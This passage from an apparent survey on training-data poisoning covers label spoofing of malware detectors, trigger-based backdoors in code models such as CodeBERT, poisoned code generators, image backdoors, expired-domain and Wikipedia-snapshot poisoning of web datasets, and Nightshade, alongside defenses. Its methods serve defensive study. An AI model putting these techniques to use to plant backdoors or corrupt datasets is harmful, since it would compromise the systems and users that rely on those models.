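One way to find backdoors is to inspect the trained detector. MNTD trains thousands of clean and backdoored models, then trains another classifier to tell them apart by their outputs. Its AUC is the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MNTD scored 0.92 against the stealthiest attack of Severi and colleagues and 0.96 against a backdoor that hid any Android malware, but at most 0.56 against the selective backdoors built in the feature table. The Severi attack used 4% poison in this test, compared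 with 0.1% to 0.2% for the selective backdoors, so selectivity may not explain the whole difference.

A defender could search for a separate backdoor in each known family. The attacker could respond by splitting a family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger.

### Changing the antivirus verdict

An attacker can also manipulate the antivirus verdicts used as training labels, which clean-label attacks leave unchanged. Many antivirus engines search for short fragments of known malware, while learned detectors combine features from much of the file. A small change to a file can therefore reverse an engine's verdict but barely affect the detector's features. The detector then trains on a wrong label, even though the attacker never had access to the label database.

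Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, call this label spoofing. They put a small, known malicious file into harmless Android apps, in a folder that antivirus engines scan but common feature extractors ignore. The apps did not run the file. They uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, and an average of 13 of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repackaged without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any. VirusTotal deleted the 160 spoofed apps at their request.

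They simulated the effect on detectors to avoid contaminating public data further. The table shows how much malware each detector caught when set to raise false alarms on 1% of benign apps. Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan are different ways of turning an app into features.

| Detector | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, Drebin | 92% | 91% | 75% | 57% |
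| Gradient boosting, Drebin | 97% | 96% | 94% | 91% |
| Neural network, Drebin | 90% | 88% | 57% | 47% |
| Random forest, MaMaDroid | 86% | 85% | 84% | 81% |
| Random forest, MalScan | 88% | 89% | 86% | 82% |

The damage depended on the model. With the same features and 10% poison, gradient boosting lost about 2 percentage points, while the neural network lost 34.

*Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2023) also compares models, using eight algorithms from decision trees to neural networks. The attack flips 10% or 20% of the labels at random, in both the benign and malicious classes. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but must be able to change labels directly. Label spoofing is more realistic for an outsider, although Lan and colleagues' method only turns benign labels into malicious ones.

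Label spoofing needs far less poison to get one legitimate app flagged as malware. Lan and colleagues simulated slightly different copies of TikTok, all labeled malicious. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, five copies (0.015% of the training set) made four of the five detectors flag the real app in every run, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80% of runs. At a stricter 0.1% rate, the linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies.

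They then tried a nearest-neighbor defense like the one for spam filters, except that it removes suspicious examples instead of relabeling them. The 100 poisoned copies were one another's neighbors, so their labels agreed. At the 1% false alarm setting, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs on every detector.

In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended label spoofing to Windows programs and to both kinds of false label, benign and malicious. By repeatedly altering and rescanning a file, they found the few bytes that an engine's verdict depended on. Changing those bytes in malware made an engine label it benign in 91% of cases, on average across 13 engines. Copying such bytes into benign programs made 10 of the engines label them malicious in 86% of cases. The modified files did not need to run, because they were meant only to enter a training set.

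The researchers then chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets and trained eight detectors on spoofed variants of them. A file counted as benign only if all 13 engines agreed. With 100 poisoned files per target, the detectors misclassified 92% of the original, unmodified targets. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.06% per target, but the poisoned files for all 60 targets made up 3.7% of the training set. With five poisoned files per target, or 0.22% of the training set in total, the detectors misclassified 56% of the targets.

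In tests on VirusTotal, the changes raised the average number of engines flagging a benign program from 0 to 26, enough for many datasets to label it malicious. For malware, the average fell from 52 to 29, still far too many for a benign label. The attack on benign software therefore appears practical, but hiding malware has so far worked only against the smaller set of 13 engines.

### Merging malware families

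Security companies also group malware by behavior, without labels, to identify new families and write signatures for them. An attacker can disrupt this by adding samples that connect separate groups. Suppose a tool links any two samples that are at most 2 units apart and puts all linked samples in one group. Two families 10 units apart would normally stay separate, but samples placed between them at 2, 4, 6 and 8 units would link them into one group.

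In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues demonstrated a poisoning attack on Malheur, an open-source tool for grouping malware. The attacker did not have to influence any antivirus verdict, because Malheur grouped samples only by their behavior.

### Reported attacks on malware feeds

There is little public evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, includes a 2020 case reported by researchers at the security company McAfee. They noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family and traced it to many similar files uploaded to a sharing platform in a short time. Someone had made the variants with a tool that automatically rewrites code. Some of the variants could not run, but systems still assigned them to the same family. The case is good evidence that someone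 flooded the platform with artificial samples, but it does not establish the motive or show that any detector became less accurate.

An older allegation concerns false labels. In 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of the antivirus company Kaspersky had accused it of altering harmless files to look malicious and submitting them anonymously to VirusTotal so that competitors' products would block the originals. Kaspersky denied this, and the accusation rested largely on unnamed sources. The evidence that false verdicts can spread is stronger. In 2010, Kaspersky openly described an experiment in which it had marked ten harmless files as malicious, and as many as 14 other companies then flagged them too.

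### Checking files before training

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested six existing defenses, and the attack's success rate under the 13-engine rule stayed between 82% and 87%. Most of these defenses look for files with unusual features or unusual training behavior, but the spoofed files closely resemble ordinary programs.

The researchers recommend recording where each file came from, limiting the number or weight of near-identical files, and running suspicious files in isolation to see what they do. Limiting near-identical files should help against label spoofing, which relies on many variants of one program, though the researchers did not test this. Observing a file's behavior could reveal a wrong label. Neither measure is likely to stop a clean-label backdoor, because the attacker can put the trigger in many different programs that really are benign.

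## Models that predict vulnerable code

Vulnerability predictors learn from source code to predict whether a piece of code, usually a single function, contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Security teams can use them to decide which code an expert should read first. An attacker who poisons a predictor could then contribute flawed code to a project with less risk that anyone notices.

There is little research on poisoning models that predict vulnerable code compared with the research on malware detectors. In *Security of Language Models for Code*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 68 papers on attacking or defending language models that process code, published between 2018 and August 2024. Only 13 involved poisoning training data, and that count includes papers on other uses of code models, such as code search and completion.

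### Where the code and labels come from

Most of the training code comes from public repositories such as GitHub. Developers record security fixes in commits. Dataset builders collect these commits and label the earlier version of every changed function as vulnerable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on vulnerability prediction and found that two datasets built this way, BigVul and Devign, were the most popular, each used in 36 papers.

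*Data and Context Matter* (2025) describes VDISC, a dataset whose labels come from static analyzers, tools that search code for risky patterns without running it. Synthetic benchmarks such as Juliet instead consist of artificial examples with known flaws.

The models range from classical algorithms that use simple code features to pretrained neural networks. CodeBERT, a common choice, comes pretrained on millions of lines of code in six programming languages, and users fine-tune it on labeled functions.

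Anyone can publish code on GitHub, but getting it into a particular dataset is harder. The public version of the Devign dataset draws on only two projects, so an attacker would need their maintainers to accept a change. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, suggest that an attacker could more easily use fake accounts to make a poisoned repository look popular, or publish an altered copy of a well-known dataset. Publishing an altered copy also lets the attacker set the labels, which someone who uploads malware to VirusTotal usually can't do.

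### Classical models in three languages

González-Manzano and Garcia-Alfaro (2025), in *On the Resilience of Traditional AI Algorithms Toward Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned classical models that predict vulnerable code in C#, C/C++ and PHP. They flipped labels, inserted dead code (code that doesn't affect what the program does) and renamed functions. The models used simple features, which can be computed quickly enough for triage.

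Poisoning did most of its harm when more than 20% of the data was false, but lower rates also affected the detection of some of the most common weakness types, such as those listed in MITRE's catalogue of software flaws. A model's overall accuracy can therefore hide worse detection of one type.

Nearest neighbors and support vector machines were the most resilient to poisoning in C# and C/C++, while the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, was the most resilient in PHP. Overall, poisoning did less harm in PHP than in the other languages.

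A nearest-neighbor model can tolerate some random label flips. Suppose it gives each new function the majority label of the five most similar training functions, and all five labels were originally right. If an attacker flips 20% of labels at random, the majority is wrong 6% of the time. This rises to 16% when 30% of labels are flipped, and to 32% when 40% are.

A companion study, *Software Vulnerability Detection under Poisoning Attacks using CNN-based Image Processing* (2024), turned code into images and classified them with a convolutional neural network, a model often used for photographs. The system was 82% to 99% accurate on more than 3,000 samples of C# and PHP. PHP was again generally more resilient than C#, this time to backdoor attacks. Since the two studies used such different models, the reason may be the PHP samples rather than the learning algorithm.

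### Wrong labels without an attacker

The meaning of a 20% threshold depends on how many labels were wrong before the attack. Several research groups have manually checked samples of functions labeled vulnerable. The table shows the share they judged correctly labeled.

| Audit | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) | 80% | 54% | not checked |
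| *DiverseVul* (2023) | not checked | 25% | 60% |
| *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) | 24% | not checked | not checked |
| Risse and colleagues | 47% | 39% | 65% |

The audits disagree partly because they define a vulnerable function differently. The 2023 data quality study could count a function as vulnerable for calling a vulnerable one, while Risse and colleagues counted only the function that caused the flaw. The 2023 study also found that all the labels it checked in Juliet were correct, but only 29% of those it checked in D2A, a dataset labeled with a static analyzer, were.

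Many of the errors arise because a security fix often changes functions that were never vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from zstd, a compression library. One fix changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. Only one had the flaw, a missing check on the size of a buffer. The fix just added debugging messages to the other three.

Zhang and Chen used an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, to check all 35,849 labels that mark code as vulnerable in the BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul datasets. The agent rebuilt old versions of the software and tried to trigger each flaw. It confirmed 57% of the labels and rejected 19%. Most of the rest remained undecided, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that there is none. Two experts reviewed 581 of the cases without knowing the agent's decisions, and agreed with at least 90% of those decisions in every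 group.

These audits cover only functions labeled vulnerable, which make up very different shares of the datasets:

- In BigVul, 4.5% of functions have this label. Risse and colleagues judged 61% of their sample wrong, which would be only 2.7% of all the labels in the dataset.
- In Devign, 47.9% of functions have this label. They judged half of their sample wrong, which would be about 24% of all labels, even if every "non-vulnerable" label is right.

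By this estimate, Devign already exceeds the 20% threshold without an attacker. Flipping another 20% of its labels at random would leave about 34% of them wrong, rather than 44%, because some flips would correct existing errors. The same attack on perfectly labeled synthetic code would leave 20% wrong. A threshold measured on one kind of dataset may therefore not apply to another.

Wrong labels also distort the measured performance of a model, because researchers usually test it on data with the same kinds of errors. When Zhang and Chen tested five detectors against corrected labels, the detectors' F1 scores fell by 4 to 27 percentage points on BigVul and by 5 to 9 on DiverseVul. Retraining on corrected labels raised the scores of four of the five detectors on each dataset. Accidental errors therefore seem to do some of the same harm as indiscriminate poisoning. However, the correction also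 removed undecided cases and changed the balance of the two classes, so wrong labels may not explain all of the change in scores.

Even with correct labels, a single function may not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable, and in every case they needed code or other information from outside the function. Yet a model that only counted words scored about as well as the best published predictors. This suggests that predictors can rely on words that happen to be more common in one class, which may also make it easy for them to learn a trigger.

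### Triggers that leave the code valid

A trigger in source code must not stop the program from compiling, or a basic check will expose it. It should also look natural to a reader and be rare in ordinary code, so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident. Li and colleagues built an attack called CodePoisoner around these requirements. It uses four kinds of trigger:

- A particular name for a function or variable.
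- A constant rewritten as a calculation, such as 7 written as 3 + 4.
- A fixed piece of dead code.
- A snippet that a language model writes to fit the surrounding code, so that each poisoned function contains a different one.

The attacker adds a trigger to defective functions and labels them non-defective. Li and colleagues poisoned about 440 functions (2% of Devign's training set) and attacked both CodeBERT and TextCNN, a small neural network trained from scratch. Accuracy on clean code changed by less than one percentage point.

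They also proposed a defense, CodeDetector, which trains a model on the suspect data and estimates how much each word influences the model's answers. It then inserts each influential word into all the test functions. If a word lowers the model's performance by at least 30%, CodeDetector treats it as part of a trigger and flags every training function that contains it.

| Trigger | Attack success, TextCNN | Attack success, CodeBERT | Share of poison flagged | Share of flagged code that was poison |
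|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 89% |
| Rewritten constant | 94% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| Fixed dead code | 99.8% | 99% | 100% | 74% |
| Snippet from a language model | 89% | 98% | 41% | 38% |

CodeDetector works well when all the poisoned functions share the same words, but much less well when the snippets vary. Li and colleagues tested three tasks but do not say which one the detection rates come from. The 30% threshold looks too high for Devign. About 52% of Devign's functions are labeled non-vulnerable, so a trigger that made CodeBERT classify every function as non-vulnerable would lower its accuracy only from 63% to about 52%, a relative drop of 17%.

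Older defenses did worse. A compiler check caught none of these triggers. ONION, which was designed for ordinary text and looks for words that seem out of place, flagged 56% of the functions poisoned with a name trigger. But the published rates imply that it flagged about half of the dataset, so it did little better than choosing functions at random.

### Backdoors from about 20 functions

An attacker may need much less than 2%. Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, showed that the choice of functions to poison matters when there are few of them. Their method trains a surrogate model and gives each candidate function the score

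$$\left|\log p(\text{safe} \mid x^{\text{trig}}) - \log p(\text{safe} \mid x^{\text{neut}})\right|$$

Here $x^{\text{trig}}$ is the function with the trigger, and $x^{\text{neut}}$ is the same function with the trigger masked or replaced by something harmless. Each $p$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to the answer "safe". A high score means the trigger itself strongly affects the answer. The attacker discards the lowest-scoring functions, draws new ones and repeats the process ten times.

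The table shows how often CodeBERT classified defective Devign functions containing the trigger as safe. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is about 20 functions, and 0.5% is about 110.

| Trigger | No poison | 0.1%, random | 0.1%, selected | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that is never true | 57% | 61% | 71% | 93% | 97% |
| Varied dead code | 56% | 58% | 74% | 90% | 98% |
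| Check that always passes | 51% | 57% | 61% | 98% | 98% |
| Name | 63% | 89% | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Rewritten constant | 58% | 54% | 61% | 85% | 87% |

Even without poison, the model missed more than half of these functions, so a 61% success rate can mean the poison had almost no effect. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only functions that the poisoned model classified as defective without the trigger. The results at 0.1% also varied considerably between runs, and Lee and colleagues ran each selected attack only three times.

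At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, however, most of the backdoors were reliable despite Devign's noisy labels. If 24% of those labels are wrong, the training set contains more than 5,000 accidental errors, compared with about 110 poisoned functions. The poisoned functions all pair the same kind of trigger with the same label, while the accidental errors share no pattern like this. The accidental errors can also help hide the poison, because a defender who rechecked every label would find nearly 50 of them for each poisoned function.

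Another way to find poisoned examples is to look at how a trained model represents each example internally. The spectral signatures method uses PCA to find the directions in which these representations vary most, then removes the examples that lie farthest along them. If the trigger strongly affects the model, the poisoned examples should be among those removed.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found that researchers had often used the spectral signature defense with poor settings. They tested it on models that write short summaries of code. Without the defense, every attack on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate. In two-thirds of the cases, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one case with a 5% poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded every time after the defense was applied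 with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with better ones.

No single setting was best in every case. Le and colleagues compared settings by measuring how often the attack still worked, but a defender cannot measure this without knowing the trigger. They also showed that the usual substitute, the share of poison removed, poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives, and they proposed a better measure.

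### Models that write vulnerable code

Some poisoning attacks target models that write code rather than check it. The attacker wants the model to produce vulnerable code, which a developer may then add to a program without noticing the flaw.

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, poisoned AI code generators without using a trigger. Their training data paired English descriptions with short pieces of Python. In some pairs, they kept the description but replaced the safe code with a vulnerable version that did the same job, such as one that turned off the check on a website's security certificate. A developer who later asks for similar code unknowingly activates the attack.

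The researchers poisoned 20 examples, or 2.9% of the training set. The table shows how often three models then wrote vulnerable code of the chosen type. One of them, Seq2Seq, is an older design without pretraining.

| Type of vulnerability | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked user input | 12% | 41% | 9% |
| Insecure configuration | 27% | 36% | 9% |
| Weak data protection | 33% | 33% | 6% |

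With up to 40 poisoned examples, just under 6% of the data, the highest rate rose to 81%. These rates cover only the requests that the attack targeted. Each type had only 33 or 34 test requests, so the 41% represents 14 vulnerable answers. Without poisoned examples, none of the models wrote vulnerable code on this test.

Cotroneo and colleagues measured correctness by comparing the generated code with a reference answer, character by character. The pretrained models' scores barely changed after poisoning, so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the attack. The models were small by current standards; CodeT5+ had 220 million parameters. The attack targeted fine-tuning, which is a separate problem from poisoning the much larger datasets used for pretraining.

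Poisoned examples are harder to detect when the attack uses no trigger, because they share no pattern that sets them apart. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three detectors on an extended version of the same dataset, with 5% to 20% of the training examples poisoned.

The best F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, on CodeT5+ with 20% poison. The published figures imply that the method flagged about 10% of the data each time, so random selection would have caught about 10% of the poison. The method caught 21% to 28% on CodeT5+ but only 2% to 10% on CodeBERT, which is no better than chance. Activation clustering, which groups examples by the model's internal activity, had an F1 score of at most 0.40 and sometimes flagged more than half of a clean dataset.

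The best detector was Semgrep, a static analyzer that looks for the vulnerabilities themselves. It caught about 60% of the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate. Its F1 score rose from 0.40 at 5% poison to 0.70 at 20%, mainly because a larger share of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At 5%, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

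## Image classifiers and image generators

Researchers have tested most backdoor defenses on images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defenses and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defenses on MNIST, a small set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a small set with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

Images are convenient for attackers because, unlike programs and network traffic, they stay valid however they are changed. Changes too small to see can also add up inside a neural network. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), each between 0 and 255. Suppose a network computes a feature by adding half of these numbers and subtracting the other half. A person would not notice if every added number rose by 2 and every subtracted number fell by 2, but the feature would change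 by 6,144, about as much as if 24 of the numbers were switched from 0 to 255. Researchers usually limit how much any single number can change, often to 8 or 16.

### Stamping a trigger on training images

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a company that pays an outsider to train its network or downloads a pretrained one. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a trigger on each copy, gives it a wrong label, and trains the network on the originals and copies together.

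On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary digits. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. For every pair, the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time and raised the error on ordinary digits by at most 0.17 percentage points.

They also attacked a network that detected and classified US traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger. The network misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within 3 percentage points of the original 90%. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

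The backdoor partly survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network was 75% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 62% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network that never had a backdoor scored 73% and 70%, respectively. The US network had neurons that responded only to the trigger, in layers that the retraining left unchanged. The paper's summary gives a larger drop of 25%, but that required multiplying these neurons' input weights by 20, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do.

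A stamped trigger also works when the victim trains a network from scratch on the poisoned data. The attacker needs to control labels but doesn't need to know the network's design. Gu and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker, and they sometimes had to adjust the training settings on MNIST to make the attack work.

An attacker who controls labels may not need to put the trigger in the training set. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reproduces an attack called FLIP, which changes labels but no pixels. The attacker first trains a network on images stamped with triggers and records how its parameters change, then searches for labels that would produce similar changes in a new network trained on the original images.

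On CIFAR-10, flipping 3% of the labels made a network trained from scratch misclassify 99.7% of images from the chosen class when they contained the trigger, a faint wave pattern across the whole image. When the trigger was a small patch in the corner, the success rate was only 32%, although FLIP's developers had reported 99.9%.

### Feature collision

Feature collision, the shortcut described earlier with a parrot and a dog, does not require control over labels. The attacker chooses a target image, such as an airplane, and a base image from the class that the victim's network should confuse it with, such as a frog. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, create the poison image $p$ by solving

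$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

- $t$ is the target image and $b$ is the base image.
- $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes for image $x$ just before its last layer, which turns them into an answer.
- $\beta$ sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image.

The first term gives the poison nearly the same features as the airplane, and the second keeps it looking like a frog. When the victim trains on the poison, the class boundary moves to put the poison on the frog side, and the airplane tends to end up there too.

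The attack works best on transfer learning, in which the victim freezes most of a pretrained network and trains only the last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, using 1,800 clean training images. The attack succeeded with one poison image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

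This test favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison. The attacker needed a copy of the frozen network but not the victim's training data. Getting a copy is plausible because many developers start from the same public networks.

A single poison image failed when the victim retrained every layer, because the early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target. The poison's features then moved back among those of ordinary frogs. Shafahi and colleagues made poison and target harder to distinguish by blending a faint copy of the target into 50 different base images. At 30% opacity, the network misclassified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The network still started from pretrained weights.

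Different networks compute different features, so a poison image that matches the target in one network may not match it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) introduced the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target's features with those of several poison images. A later version, bullseye polytope, places the target's features near the center of the poisons' features.

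### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, designed poison for networks trained from scratch. At each step, training uses a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to change each parameter. If the attacker could add the airplane to the training set with the label "frog", its gradient would teach the network the wrong answer directly. A clean-label attacker can't do this but can alter real frog images so that their gradient points in nearly the same direction. The attacker minimizes

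$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient for the target image with the wrong label, and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has only two parameters and $g_t$ is (3, 4). If the unaltered frogs have the gradient (4, −3), the cosine similarity is 0, and a small training step on them doesn't bring the airplane closer to being classified as a frog. If the attacker's pixel changes turn the frogs' gradient into (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and a small training step on them does bring the airplane closer to being classified as a frog.

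The attacker needs to know the design of the victim's network and have one trained network of that design, but does not need the rest of the training data, the victim's starting parameters or the order of the training images.

Victims usually crop and flip training images at random, which weakens the poison. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 16, the attack always succeeded when the victim didn't crop and flip the images, but only 33% of the time when the victim did. The success rate rose to 91% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while designing the poison.

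ImageNet, a standard dataset with more than a million training images, had been too large for earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of it, changing each pixel value by at most 8, and misled a newly trained network 80% of the time. Creating the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor. They estimated that the best earlier method would have taken more than 500 days.

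The attack was weaker against a system whose design the attacker did not know. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model on a customer's data. The attacker's chosen label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

### The same attacks under equal conditions

The success rates above come from different networks, datasets and limits on pixel changes. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first recreated the original experiments for four attacks, then tested six attacks under common rules. They chose targets at random, ran 100 trials per test on CIFAR-10, poisoned 1% of the training data and allowed pixel changes of at most 8.

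In the table, "known" means the attacker has the victim's pretrained network. The from-scratch figures are averages over three network designs, only one of which the attacker knew. The last two attacks are clean-label backdoors.

| Attack | Original setup | Transfer, known | Transfer, unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
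| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The attacks succeeded much less often after small changes to the original experiments. With a more common training algorithm and random crops and flips, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target image horizontally reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, so this attack would be unreliable against a physical object photographed from different angles. Some of the original poison images were also visibly altered, including a "cat" that was unrecognizable.

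The ranking of attacks also depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time against models trained from scratch, and gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence that an attack is harmless.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested three of these attacks under the same benchmark protocol, with 20 trials per setting on CIFAR-10, 500 poison images and changes of at most 8. Without a defense, feature collision succeeded in 15% of trials, bullseye polytope in 100% and gradient matching in 75%. The first two were transfer learning tests in which the attacker knew the pretrained network. Gradient matching did much better than its 26% in the older benchmark, partly because the attacker always knew the network's design. Feature collision is therefore still weak under the common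 rules, but a well-informed attacker can use much more effective attacks.

### Images and captions from the web

Larger models learn from images and captions scraped from the web. Contrastive models such as CLIP use one network to convert images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training makes the lists similar for an image and its own caption, and different for mismatched pairs. The model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

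Nobody checks hundreds of millions of captions by hand, so an attacker only needs to get the poison into the dataset, not make it look natural. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found a cheap way to do this. Many datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

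The table shows how much of several datasets was exposed in this way. The last column gives the minimum share of images an attacker could control for $1,000.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.5% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
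| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.5% | 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% |

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year. New datasets are vulnerable too, because collecting one takes months. Gathering COYO-700M's image addresses took nearly a year, and on the day the dataset was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

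The attacker cannot edit the captions, but can choose domains whose images already have captions that mention the right subject. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a private copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP-style model on it from scratch. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong class 60% of the time. In a second test, it made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

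The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but they found no sign that anyone had done so. The one suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a speculator who had replaced the images with advertisements.

A dataset's publisher can prevent this attack by including a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Users then discard any image that no longer matches its hash. This also removes harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Within about nine months of LAION-400M's release, 183 million of its images, nearly half the dataset, had changed measurably. Hashes also cannot help if an image was already poisoned when the publisher collected it.

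Six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted the recommended checks. Three datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, did not provide hashes.

Poisoning an image network can compromise language models that use it to process images. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BadVision, an attack that poisons the network so that it treats images with a trigger as an image the attacker has chosen. The language model then describes the attacker's image. The paper also covers Shadowcast, which makes a model describe one concept when given an image of another.

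### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia supplies training data for many models, especially language models. It accounted for more than 75% of the words used to train BERT and 1.5% of the Pile, a larger text collection. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors usually remove vandalism within minutes.

Developers normally train on official snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia creates these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying articles in a predictable order, which takes nearly a day. An attacker can estimate to the minute when a particular article will be copied and edit it just beforehand. The snapshot keeps the change permanently, even if an editor reverses it on the live site soon afterwards. The attack requires no money, only the time it takes to make the edit.

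Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which would make the timing harder to predict. It could also hold back recent edits and remove any that trusted moderators reverse before publishing the snapshot. This would protect the snapshot even if an attacker guessed the right time, as long as a moderator noticed the edit.

### Poisoning image generators

Nightshade is a tool for poisoning text-to-image models that artists can apply to their work before posting it online. It differs in purpose from most attacks in this literature because the attacker may be the image's owner and the victim may be a company that uses the image without permission.

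*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how Nightshade works. If an artist wants a generator to confuse dogs with cats, Nightshade uses an existing generator to make a picture of a cat, then slightly alters the artist's picture of a dog until the features a model extracts from it resemble those of the cat. The picture still looks like a dog to a person and is still captioned "dog", but a model trained on the picture and caption learns to associate the word with cat features. Nightshade resembles feature collision, but it corrupts a concept instead of targeting one test image.

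Tens of poisoned images can be enough to attack an image generator, even though generators train on huge datasets, because the effect depends on how many training images show the targeted concept. If a dataset has 500 images of a rare dog breed, adding 50 poisoned ones makes 9% of that breed's images poisoned. The damage can also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" may affect "puppy" and "wolf".

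These results date from 2024, and a newer generator might need more poison if its training set has more clean images of each concept. Nightshade does not affect a model that has already finished training. A company might detect the poison by checking whether an image's features match its caption, though the check could fail if it uses a network that Nightshade does not fool.

Other attacks on generators have commercial aims. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons the training data so that a generator adds a brand's logo to its pictures even when the user's request contains no trigger.

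### General defenses tested on images

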